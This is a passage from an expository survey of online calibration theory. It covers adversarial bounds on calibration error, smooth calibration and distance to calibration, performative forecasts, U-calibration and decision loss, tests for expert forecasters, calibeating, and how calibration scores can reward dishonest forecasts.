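Dagan and colleagues also raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$, using an adversary who never looks at the forecasts. A board with four cells and two rounds illustrates his strategy. He first picks one of the two middle cells, then tosses a coin to choose between the left end and the right end. The sign the labeller put in the middle cell survives with probability 1/2, whichever sign it is. On larger boards he makes similar random choices at many scales, so that every sign has a known minimum chance of surviving. He can draw the whole sequence of cells, and then all the weather, before the first forecast.

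Qiao and Valiant had conjectured that their adversary didn't need to be adaptive, but Ji and Gu note that a standard way to prove this doesn't work in general for ordinary calibration error. In many online problems, an oblivious adversary can copy an adaptive one by simulating the game beforehand against the forecaster's average prediction. A forecaster who always states her average prediction is deterministic, so an adaptive adversary can force an error of T/2 on her. If this method were valid here, an oblivious adversary could force the same error on every randomised forecaster, which would contradict Foster and Vohra's theorem.

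### The 2026 results

Like Hart's forecaster, the one by Dagan and colleagues came without a practical algorithm. In July 2026 Zhang gave a version that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of T. Zhang's forecaster gives the procedure of Dagan and colleagues an estimate of each day's chance of rain instead of the true figure. It also uses a correction based on Blackwell's theorem, as Foster's rule does, to control the difference between the estimates and the actual weather. The error is the same as before apart from a logarithmic factor.

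The running time for $T$ forecasts is about $T^{3.5}$ steps, again ignoring a logarithmic factor. A million forecasts would take about $10^{21}$ steps, or more than 30,000 years at a billion steps a second.

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. Its labelling strategy has two phases instead of the earlier strategy's four, which made it simple enough to search numerically for good settings. The strategy leaves at most about $n^{0.008}\,t^{0.957}$ signs after t rounds on n cells. Before rounding, the exponents add up to 0.9657, so ε is about 0.0343.

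Dai and Fishelson also improved the step from labeller to forecaster, which now needs only about log T copies of the game and gives an error of order

$$T^{\frac{2+\varepsilon}{3+2\varepsilon}}.$$

The older conversion would have given an exponent of about 0.6648 for the same ε. Like Dagan and colleagues, they rely on the minimax theorem and give no practical algorithm.

The table gives the main bounds, with every constant set to one:

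| Source | Kind of bound | Error | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra (1998) | Upper | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Dagan and colleagues | Upper | $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$, ε unspecified | Below 10,000 |
| Zhang | Upper, polynomial time | As above, times log T | Depends on ε |
| Dai and Fishelson | Upper | $T^{0.662942288}$ | About 9,500 |
| Dagan and colleagues | Lower, even if oblivious | $T^{0.54389}$ | About 1,800 |
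| Qiao and Valiant | Lower | $T^{0.528}$ | About 1,500 |
| Fair coin | Lower | $T^{0.5}$ | 1,000 |

### What is still open

The best possible exponent is between 0.54389 and 0.662942288. Ji and Gu (November 2026) also cite 0.54389 as the best known lower bound. The calibration errors implied by the two exponents differ by a factor of about five at a million forecasts and about 27 at a trillion.

Better settings for Dai and Fishelson's current method could lower its exponent by only about six billionths. A much better labeller would help more, but it would not close the gap, because the exponent in their formula falls only to 3/5 even as ε approaches 1. If the true exponent is near 0.544, reaching it will require a different way to build the forecaster.

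Researchers have settled the rate for two related measures. Ji and Gu proved a rate of $\sqrt{T}$ for smooth calibration error, which pools nearly equal forecasts. For multicalibration, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves a lower bound of $T^{2/3}$, which matches the known upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration is therefore strictly easier than multicalibration, because its error can grow more slowly than $T^{2/3}$.

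The improvement hardly matters in practice. With constants set to one, it lowers the average error at a million forecasts from 0.01 to 0.0095. The number of forecasts would have to reach about $10^{81}$ before the improvement cut the error in half.

Including the constants makes the comparison worse. Hart's proof guarantees an error of at most 10,000 for a million forecasts, with no hidden constant. The constant in Dai and Fishelson's labelling bound is about $10^{20}$, so their guarantee is empty at that length, where the error can't exceed a million anyway. The lower bounds also have poor constants. Qiao and Valiant's proof includes a factor of 1/1440, and for a million forecasts the error it proves unavoidable is smaller than the 400 or so that a fair coin produces. At that scale, Foster's rule from 1999 is still the more practical choice.

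## What survives when the other side sees the forecast first?

A user who reads each forecast before deciding the outcome can keep the ordinary calibration error at T/2 or more over T rounds, even if the forecaster randomises. The forecaster can still achieve a slightly weaker form of calibration, and doesn't need to randomise to do so.

### Forgiving the last digit

Suppose a forecaster faces the contrarian for 1,000 days and alternates between a 49.9% and a 50.1% chance of rain. It rains every time she says 49.9% and stays dry every time she says 50.1%. Each of the two forecasts adds 500 × 0.501 = 250.5 to her calibration error, for a total of 501, a little over half the number of days. Because it rained on exactly half the days, she would have been perfectly calibrated with the same weather if she had said 50% every day, a change of only 0.1 percentage points to each forecast.

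The calibration distance is the total change in the forecasts needed to make them perfectly calibrated in hindsight:

$$\text{CalDist} = \min_{q} \sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t - q_t|$$

Here $p_t$ is the forecast in round t, and q ranges over all sequences of forecasts with zero calibration error on the same outcomes. In the example, the distance is at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

The distance to calibration can never exceed the ordinary calibration error. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, prove this by replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed when it was stated, which is always possible. Suppose an assistant was right on six of ten answers at 70% and three of five at 90%. Changing all fifteen forecasts to 60% makes them perfectly calibrated. The changes add up to 10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5,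 which is the assistant's calibration error. A smaller total change may also work, so the distance may be lower than this.

Smooth calibration error pools nearby forecasts in a different way. With $y_t$ for the outcome (1 or 0), it is

$$\text{smCE} = \max_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{T} w(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t)$$

The function w gives every possible forecast a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts do. If the weights could differ freely, the formula would be largest with a weight of 1 wherever it rained more often than forecast and −1 wherever it rained less often, and it would give the ordinary calibration error. Because of the limit, the weights at 49.9% and 50.1% can differ by at most 0.002. The two gaps of 250.5 have opposite signs, so they nearly cancel, leaving a smooth calibration error of 250.5 × 0.002, or about 0.5.

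Larger mistakes still add to the smooth error. If a forecaster says 20% on 500 days and 80% on another 500, and it rains on half the days in each group, her ordinary error is 300 and her smooth error is 90. Both grow in proportion to T if this pattern continues.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves that smooth calibration error equals, up to a constant factor, a relaxed distance called the lower distance to calibration. Ji and Gu describe the sequential version of this lower distance as one that allows randomised repairs. The true distance can be larger, and it can't be determined exactly from pairs of forecasts and outcomes alone. According to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026), no estimate from such data can be better than within a quadratic factor, and smooth calibration error is essentially as good as any. Ignoring constants, an average smooth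 error of 0.01 is compatible with an average distance anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1.

The pooling discards information. Foster and Hart give the example of a forecaster who says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. It rains on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%, so she is smoothly calibrated. But a listener who noticed the last digit could predict rain far better than one who read both forecasts as 30%.

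### Forecasts that may leak

Foster and Hart call forecasts "leaky" when the other player learns them before choosing the outcome. Leaks don't weaken a deterministic forecaster's guarantee if it covers every sequence of outcomes. The forecasts depend only on past outcomes, so the adversary could have computed them without a leak. However the adversary uses them, the result is still a sequence of outcomes that the guarantee covers.

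A forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration, but not ordinary calibration, when the other side sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, constructed a forecaster with this guarantee. They called the property weak calibration, which Foster and Hart later showed to be essentially equivalent to smooth calibration.

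Kakade and Foster's forecaster keeps a record at each point of a grid, say at every 10%. A forecast between two grid points counts partly towards each, so 46% counts 0.4 towards 40% and 0.6 towards 50%. Suppose the record for 40% has 6 more rainy days than forecast, and the record for 50% has 4 fewer. Foster's rule would toss a weighted coin between 40% and 50%, while theirs states the number at which the two errors balance, which is 46% because 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4.

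If it now rains, her forecast was too low by 0.54. Of this, 0.216 goes to the record for 40%, where the excess grows, and 0.324 goes to the record for 50%, where the shortfall shrinks. To a first approximation, the square of the error at 40% rises by 2 × 6 × 0.216 = 2.592, and the square of the error at 50% falls by 2 × 4 × 0.324 = 2.592. If it is sunny instead, the signs reverse and the changes still cancel, so an adversary gains nothing from reading the 46%. Under Foster's rule the changes cancel only on average over the coin toss, which is why the coin has to stay hidden. Under both rules, the sum of the squared errors grows by at most 1 a round.

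Listeners can even recover ordinary calibration from such a public forecast if each of them privately rounds it at random. In Kakade and Foster's example, the forecaster announces 0.8606, and a listener who wants two digits reads it as 0.87 with probability 0.06 and as 0.86 otherwise. The adversary may know the announced figure, as long as he has to act before he learns how the listener rounded it. This also works for the forecaster who alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%. A listener who rounds to a multiple of 10% reads 49.9% as 50% with probability 0.99 and as 40% otherwise. Over the 1,000 days, the listener's calibration error is typically about 7, compared with 501 for the announced forecasts.

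Foster and Kakade, in *Calibration via Regression*, get a similar guarantee from a standard statistical tool. Ordinary regression isn't enough. If the first 500 days are dry and the next 500 wet, a forecaster who states the running average is too low throughout the wet half, by a total of almost 350. Foster and Kakade's remedy is to include the forecast itself among the variables in the regression. The forecaster then has to find a number that the regression returns when she feeds that number into it. For a rain forecast she can find it with a simple line search, and for any d continuous weightings chosen in advance the error on each is at most

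$$2\sqrt{(T+1)(d+1)\ln(T+1)}.$$

With many possible outcomes the search becomes much harder, as Hazan and Kakade, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, show.

Foster and Hart's own forecaster is deterministic too, and it uses only a fixed number of recent rounds. They also observe that Foster's 1999 rule is smoothly calibrated even when the other side sees its forecasts first, provided its grid of possible forecasts is fine. This is because the rule randomises between neighbouring values, which count as nearly the same under smooth calibration.

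### Almost-One-Step-Ahead

In 2024 Mingda Qiao and Letian Zheng proved that some forecaster can keep the expected calibration distance to order √T. Their forecaster was the solution to a game whose size is doubly exponential in T, so nobody could run it, and they asked for an explicit and efficient deterministic method. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found one, Almost-One-Step-Ahead, that can be written in a few lines.

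It starts from an imaginary forecaster who cheats a little. She picks two neighbouring values on a grid of 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, looks at the weather, and only then states whichever of the two is closer to what happened. The real forecaster can't do this, but she can keep the cheat's record for her and stay within one grid step of her. Each round has three steps:

1. In the cheat's record, find two neighbouring values such that it has not rained too rarely at the lower one or too often at the higher one. Such a pair always exists, because it can't rain too rarely on days with a forecast of 0% or too often on days with a forecast of 100%.
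2. State either of the two values. The choice makes no difference to the guarantee.
3. After seeing the weather, add the day to the cheat's record, under the higher value if it rained and under the lower one if it stayed dry.

The table below shows this method against the contrarian, using a grid of tenths. The forecaster always picks the lowest suitable pair and states its lower value. The last column gives the excess of rain in the cheat's record at the value where she has just entered the day.

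| Day | Pair | Stated | Weather | Recorded under | Excess there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 10% | 0% | rain | 10% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 10%, 20% | 10% | rain | 20% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 20%, 30% | 20% | rain | 30% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 30%, 40% | 30% | rain | 40% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 40%, 50% | 40% | rain | 50% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 50%, 60% | 50% | dry | 50% | 0 |
| 7 | 40%, 50% | 40% | rain | 50% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 50%, 60% | 50% | dry | 50% | 0 |

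From day 5 on, the forecaster alternates between 40% and 50%, and the contrarian makes her wrong every time. After 100 days her ordinary calibration error is 56.2. The cheat's error is only 3. It rained on 48 of the 96 days recorded as 50%, so those days add no error, and all of it comes from the other four recorded values, which have one day each. The real forecasts differ from the recorded ones by 5.2 in total, so her calibration distance is at most 5.2 + 3 = 8.2.

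The general bound follows the same two steps. A rainy day always goes to a value where it has not rained too often, and a dry day to a value where it has not rained too rarely. The new error and the old one therefore never have the same sign, and the gap at each value never exceeds 1. With m + 1 values, the cheat's calibration error is at most m + 1. The real forecasts are at most 1/m away from the cheat's in each round, which adds at most T/m. So

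$$\text{CalDist} \;\le\; \frac{T}{m} + m + 1 \;=\; 2\sqrt{T} + 1 \quad \text{when } m = \sqrt{T}.$$

This bound is deterministic, holds for every sequence of outcomes, and has no hidden constant. For a million forecasts it is 2,001, or about 0.002 per forecast. A forecaster who doesn't know T in advance can start with a small guess and restart with double the guess whenever the game runs past it, as in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024). The bounds for the separate runs then add up to a constant multiple of √T.

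### Why nobody can beat √T

Fair coin tosses force an ordinary calibration error of order √T, but the smooth calibration error can stay much smaller because the forecaster can correct for an excess of heads. If heads have come up 20 more times than she forecast, she can say 51% instead of 50% for the next 2,000 tosses to make up the difference. This reduces the smooth error, which pools the 51% forecasts with the 50% ones, but not the ordinary error, which counts them separately. Qiao and Zheng showed that such corrections can keep the smooth error against fair coins down to a power of log T. Their best adversary tossed coins until the error happened to be large and then repeated one outcome, which forced an error of order $T^{1/3}$.

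Ji and Gu closed the gap by using an adversary that makes corrections difficult. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra developed some of the proof ideas under their guidance.

The adversary tracks S, the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. Each day he makes it rain with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{S}{4r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{3}.$$

In a game of 10,000 days, r is about 33. If it has rained on 20 more days than the forecasts implied, the chance of rain is 65%. Once S reaches r in either direction, the adversary keeps the weather the same until the end. After too much rain, for example, it rains every day, and no probability the forecaster states can reduce the excess.

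Two weightings are enough to detect her miscalibration. A weight of 1 on every forecast, or −1 on every forecast, measures the size of S. A weight of 1/2 − p on a forecast of p measures the error she adds by correcting S. To bring S down from 20, she must forecast above the 65% chance of rain, say 66%. S then falls by an average of 0.01 a day. The weight at 66% is −0.16, so the score on the second weighting rises by an average of 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.0016 a day. If the chance of rain were 50%, the same correction would mean forecasting 51%, and the score would rise by only 0.0001 a day.

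The forecaster has to keep correcting, because chance alone would carry S to the limit. The probability of rain stays between 1/4 and 3/4 until the freeze, so luck adds at least 3/16 a day to the expected square of S. Offsetting that growth for the whole game gives her an error of about 9√T/128 on the second weighting, or about 7 when T is 10,000. If she corrects too little and S reaches r, the constant weighting gives an error of at least 33. Ji and Gu combine the two cases to prove that every forecaster has an expected smooth calibration error of at least 9√T/155 and an expected calibration distance of at least 9√T/310.

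The same bounds provably hold for an oblivious adversary who simulates the forecaster's average predictions beforehand. This simulation fails for ordinary calibration, but it works here because, under these weightings, a forecaster who randomises scores no better on average than one who states her average prediction.

When error is measured as distance from calibration, reading the forecasts first helps an adversary by at most a factor of about 70, however long the game lasts. Against Almost-One-Step-Ahead, an adversary who reads every forecast can't force a distance above 2√T + 1, while one who fixes every outcome in advance can already force 9√T/310. With ordinary calibration error, reading the forecasts raises the error he can force from less than order $T^{2/3}$ to at least T/2.

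### When the forecast changes the outcome

Most people who read a forecast don't want to defeat it, but they may still react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) contrasts two cases. A platform that predicts you will like a video displays it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A traffic service that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers there and fills it, so the prediction is self-defeating. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make public economic forecasting impossible.

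Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing on election forecasts in the same year, replied that a correct public forecast can exist. Let f(p) be the chance of the event once people have heard the forecast p. A forecast comes true in this sense if p = f(p). Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is

$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p.$$

If a forecaster announces a 20% chance of a traffic jam, more people drive and the chance rises to 68%, while a forecast of 80% keeps drivers away and lowers it to 32%. A forecast of 50% is accurate because the chance of a jam is then also 50%. An accurate forecast exists whenever the chance of a jam, f(p), varies continuously with the forecast p. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1.

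One simple way to look for a forecast that stays correct once published is to use the last observed frequency as the next forecast. Starting from 20%, this gives 68%, 39%, 56% and 46%, and the forecasts approach 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review theorems showing that the machine-learning equivalent, repeated retraining, converges when the response is not too sensitive to the model. A steeper response can prevent convergence. If f(p) = 1 − p, the forecasts alternate between 20% and 80% forever, although 50% would be correct.

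Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, raises a practical objection to the 1954 result. To calculate the right forecast, the forecaster has to know how people will respond to it, including how far they will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, adds a theoretical limit. Even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

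Smooth calibration answers Palacio-Vera's objection when the other side's response to the forecast is fixed and continuous. Let f(p) be the frequency with which the event happens when the forecast is p. Whenever the forecast is near p, the event happens with a frequency near f(p), so a forecaster can stay smoothly calibrated only if most of her forecasts nearly satisfy p = f(p). Foster and Hart point out that a method guaranteed to stay smoothly calibrated even when the other side sees each forecast first must therefore find such points without being told f.

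If the response to a forecast jumps, there may be no forecast that equals the probability it produces. The contrarian's response jumps from 1 to 0 at 50%, but a much smaller jump can have the same effect. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the chance of the event is p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 50% and p − 0.01 when it is higher, so every fixed forecast is wrong by 0.01. Tossing a fair coin to choose between 50% and 50.1% makes the forecast correct on average, because the mean forecast is 50.05% and the event happens with probability (0.51 + 0.491)/2, also 50.05%. Jumps like this occur in practice, for instance when school counsellors give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of success falls below a cutoff.

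*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* also gives a general method that doesn't require continuity. The method starts with a forecaster who can withstand an adversary who sees each forecast, and has her forecast for n people in turn. For each new person, it then draws one of her n past forecasting rules at random and uses it. The resulting forecasts are calibrated on the outcomes they help to cause, up to an error that shrinks like 1/√n.

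These forecasts can still be inaccurate. In the example with the small jump, forecasts near 50% have a Brier score of about 0.25, the worst any fixed forecast can get there. If the forecaster said 0% every time, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and her Brier score would be 0.01. She would be more accurate because she had changed the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

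A self-fulfilling forecast can let a forecaster choose the outcome. Palacio-Vera describes bank runs as cases in which everyone does what they expect the others to do. If depositors fully believe the forecaster, predicting a run with certainty causes one and predicting no run prevents one, so she would be perfectly calibrated either way.

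## How useful is a calibrated forecast to someone who acts on it?

Forecasts can be almost perfectly calibrated and still mislead people who act on them. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, all of them dry, and 49.99% on the other half, all of them wet. Over 1,000 days, her calibration distance is at most 0.1. But a listener who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% would be wrong on all 1,000 days, carrying it when it is dry and leaving it at home when it rains. Someone who ignored the forecasts and always took an umbrella would be wrong on only 500.

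A tiny change in a forecast barely affects the calibration distance, but it can reverse the listener's decision. She can reduce the resulting errors by adding random noise to the forecasts. If she shifts each one at random by up to one percentage point either way, she will be wrong about 505 times instead of 1,000. Hartline and colleagues prove that suitable noise turns an average calibration distance of ε into an average loss of order √ε for any decision-maker, and that no adjustment made without seeing the outcomes can guarantee a better rate. The Almost-One-Step-Ahead method keeps the total distance to order √T over T rounds, so adding noise to its forecasts leaves a total loss of order $T^{3/4}$. With constants set to one, that is about 32,000 for a million forecasts. A forecaster who aims directly at good decisions can reduce the total loss to order √T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

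### Low regret for every listener

Forecasters rarely know what their listeners will do with a forecast. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) represents each listener by a loss function ℓ(p, x), the penalty when the forecast is p and the outcome is x. A loss function is proper if stating the true probability minimises the expected penalty. The squared error in the Brier score is proper. So is the loss of a listener who trusts the forecast and takes the action that looks best, because the true probability leads her to the action with the lowest expected loss. For the umbrella decision, this loss is 1 when she chooses wrongly and 0 when she chooses correctly.

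Her regret is the extra loss she suffers compared with hearing the same number every day, namely the overall frequency of rain, β:

$$\text{Reg}_\ell = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\, \ell(p_t, x_t) - \ell(\beta, x_t) \,\Big]$$

In the umbrella example, the regret is 1,000 − 500 = 500. The U-calibration error is the largest regret over all proper losses with values between −1 and 1. If this error grows more slowly than T, no listener does noticeably worse in the long run by trusting the forecasts than by relying on the overall frequency.

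A better score on one proper loss doesn't guarantee that a forecast is more useful to someone who acts on it. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of the events happen, and a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.2, which beats the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. Her listener bets on each event. Betting on the event wins 90 cents if it happens and loses 10 cents if it doesn't, while betting against it wins 10 cents if it doesn't happen and loses 90 cents if it does. Over 1,000 bets, a listener who trusts her makes $300, while one who always hears 50% bets on the event every time and makes $400.

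Calibration protects anyone who acts on a forecast, because their regret can't exceed four times the calibration error. But a miscalibrated forecast can also leave them with no regret. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 25% chance of rain on days that all turn out dry and a 75% chance on an equal number of days that all turn out wet. She is miscalibrated, yet nobody would do better with a constant forecast of 50%.

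A forecaster who wants to keep regret low for everyone could try stating the frequency of rain so far, because the overall frequency is the best constant forecast in hindsight under every proper loss. Under the Brier score, her regret grows only like log T. But a rain-maker who alternates between wet and dry days, as the contrarian did against Dawid's forecaster, can make the umbrella-carrier wrong every day.

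The forecaster can avoid this by adding a random number of imaginary outcomes of each kind to the record before she calculates the frequencies (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2024, *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*). With K possible outcomes and T forecasts, her expected regret is then at most 4√(KT) for every bounded proper loss, and no method can improve on the order √(KT). For nine outcomes and a million forecasts, √(KT) is 3,000, while the best bound the paper cites for ordinary calibration, $T^{K/(K+1)}$, is about 250,000. The guarantee covers each listener's expected regret separately, so on any particular run the listener with the highest regret may do worse.

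Imaginary outcomes also make the forecasts worse for listeners whose losses change gradually. If a million days are all dry, the frequency forecaster has almost no regret under the Brier score. The randomised method of Kleinberg and colleagues gives a 100% chance of rain with a probability of at least 12% on each of the first thousand days or so, which adds about 119 to its regret. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the earlier methods all have this flaw and that a forecaster can avoid it by adding noise to the forecast itself and reducing that noise over time. By day 10,000 the noise is only about one percentage point, which is still enough to hide from a rain-maker which side of a threshold the forecast will fall on. The variances of the noise add up to order log T. A single forecaster therefore achieves regret of about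 √T for every bounded proper loss and log T for the smooth ones, including the Brier score. With K > 2 outcomes, the general bound has a factor of $K^{5/4}$ instead of √K.

### Calibration decision loss

Low regret can still leave a listener with an easily avoidable loss. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is 20% or more will carry it every day if the forecaster says 25% on dry days and 75% on wet ones. Her regret is zero, because she would also carry it every day with a constant forecast of 50%. But she could leave it at home on dry days if she checked the record and saw that it never rains when the forecast is 25%.

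Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss is the largest value of this missed gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. For each decision, the gain is how much more the listener would have earned on average if each forecast had been replaced with how often the event actually happened when that forecast was given. The loss is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts, so it is a stricter standard than U-calibration. Even so, Hu and Wu give an efficient forecaster whose cumulative loss over $T$ forecasts is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ against any adversary. No forecaster can achieve this for ordinary calibration error, which an adversary can force to order $T^{0.54389}$.

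The decision loss is smaller than the calibration error because a miscalibrated forecast harms a listener only if correcting it would change her decision. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. The average calibration error is 0.2, but a listener who acts only when the chance of rain is above 50% loses nothing, because she would make the same decisions with the corrected forecasts.

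Hu and Wu illustrate the difference in rates with a forecaster who uses √T different values equally often. Each value occurs √T times, and differs from the actual frequency of the event by about as much as chance alone would cause. In a record of 10,000 forecasts, she uses 100 values, each off by 0.1, so the calibration error is 1,000. For a listener with a threshold of 50%, only the roughly 2,000 forecasts between 40% and 60% can be on the opposite side of the threshold from the actual frequency. Each of these adds at most 0.2 to the listener's loss on average, for a total of at most 400.

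| Forecasts | Values used | Error at each value | Calibration error | Most that a listener with a 50% threshold can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |

The second record is 10,000 times as long and its calibration error is 1,000 times as large, but the listener's maximum loss is only 100 times as large, in line with √T. The same reasoning covers more complicated decisions, because any decision with bounded payoffs is equivalent to a weighted mixture of decisions with a single threshold. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) has since given the first guarantee of about √T for calibrated medians, such as a predicted delivery time that is as likely to be too early as too late.

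Calibration decision loss is harder to measure than to keep low. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts all lie between 1/3 and 2/3 and never repeat. Each forecast value then has only one outcome, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the loss calculated from the record is at least 1/9, however long the record. They propose that listeners round the forecasts before acting on them, so that many forecasts share a value and an inspector can check the rounded values. With about 100 values for a million forecasts, the error from rounding and chance is of order 0.01. They also construct a more refined measure with a nearly optimal error rate.

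### Can a test tell an expert from an impostor?

A listener can have all these guarantees even if the forecaster knows nothing about the weather. Foster and Vohra's forecaster is calibrated against every rain-maker without knowing what he will do. One response is to look for a better test that only a real expert can pass.

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that no such test exists if it must end after a fixed number of rounds. The test may use the forecasts and outcomes in any way, as long as a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass (say, with a probability of at least 95%), whatever those probabilities are. An ignorant forecaster then has a randomised strategy that passes with about the same probability on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof uses the minimax theorem, as Hart's did, because a forecaster who was told the true probabilities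 in advance could repeat them and pass.

Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to tests that can go on forever and reject a forecaster at any time. An ignorant forecaster can still pass if each rejection depends only on her predictions for the rounds so far. A test can catch her only if it uses her predictions for situations that have not yet arisen.

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg had already described a test of that kind in 2006. The forecaster starts by giving a complete theory, which assigns a probability to every possible course of events, and the test compares it with an infinite sequence of outcomes. An expert with the true theory passes with probability one, while an impostor is certain to fail on uncountably many sequences, however she randomises. In practice the test gives little protection against impostors, because nobody can observe an infinite sequence and the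 actual one may not be among the ones she fails on. It also doesn't apply to a forecaster who only states a probability for the next event.

Limits on computing power help more. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra showed in 2009 that some quick, finite tests are hard to cheat because an ignorant forecaster would have to solve a difficult computational problem to pass. For example, the first outcomes, read as binary digits, might spell out a large number and the later ones its prime factors. The test rejects anyone who gave those later outcomes a probability below 1%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will fail at most 1% of the time, because she gives the factors such a low probability only if they really are that unlikely. An ignorant forecaster has to give the correct factors a probability of at least 1%, so she needs a way of finding them. Sandroni proved that she still has a winning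 strategy, but she may not be able to carry it out.

### Calibration and refinement

Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone. They split the score into two parts, calibration and refinement. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The refinement part is the average variance of outcomes among days with the same forecast. A low refinement score means the forecaster has separated the wet days from the dry ones, regardless of the probabilities she assigned to them.

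Here is a record of 200 days:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 40 | (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| 20% | 100 | 10 | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.05 | 0.165 |

Her Brier score is 0.05 + 0.165 = 0.215. It rained on 50 of the 200 days, so someone who said 25% every day would have been perfectly calibrated, with a refinement score and a Brier score of 0.1875. That is a better Brier score than hers, even though the constant forecast doesn't distinguish one day from another. Her lower refinement score shows that she can separate rainier days from drier ones, but the probabilities she gives them are miscalibrated.

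Wrong labels are easy to fix in hindsight. Changing 70% to 40% and 20% to 10% lowers the Brier score to 0.165. Foster and Hart use the term "calibeating" for making this improvement while the forecasts are still coming in. Their simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster gave the same number. If it has rained on 12 of the 30 days on which she said 70%, the next 70% becomes 40%. This works for any forecasts and any weather, even if an adversary chooses both.

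*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibeating is as hard as keeping regret low separately for each number the forecaster uses. For the Brier score, the total regret is of order |Q| log T, where |Q| is the number of different values she uses and T is the number of forecasts. No method can improve on this rate. With 100 different values, a million forecasts and constant factors set to one, the regret is about 0.0014 per forecast. The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated themselves, but Chen and colleagues also give a method for yes-or-no events that achieves calibration and the best calibeating rate together.

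Calibeating can't supply knowledge that the original forecasts lack, so an adversary can do harm by removing knowledge while leaving calibration intact. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence in half its answers and 30% in the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. An adversary then confuses it until it can't tell the two groups apart and states 60% for every answer. It is right 60% of the time, so it is still perfectly calibrated, and its U-calibration error and calibration decision loss are also zero. But its refinement score worsens from 0.15 to 0.24. A listener who gains one point by acting on a correct answer and loses three by acting on a wrong one needs at least 75% confidence to act. Before the attack, she gained an average of 0.6 points by acting on each 90% answer, but now no answer reaches her threshold.

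### Calibration scores and honest forecasts

A forecaster may also deliberately throw away information to improve her calibration score. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes weather that comes in three-day blocks. A fair coin decides whether the first day is wet, the second day is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster who knows this gives the chance of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 days she forecasts 100 coin tosses, and her calibration error is typically about 4 by chance.

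A strategic forecaster gets a calibration error of zero. She says 50% on the first day of each block. If that day is wet, she says 50% again on the second day, which she knows will be dry. If it is dry, she says 50% again on the third day, which she knows will be wet. Each block then has one wet day and one dry day for which she said 50%. But she said 50% on 100 days when she knew the weather, so her total squared error is 50, compared with the honest forecaster's 25.

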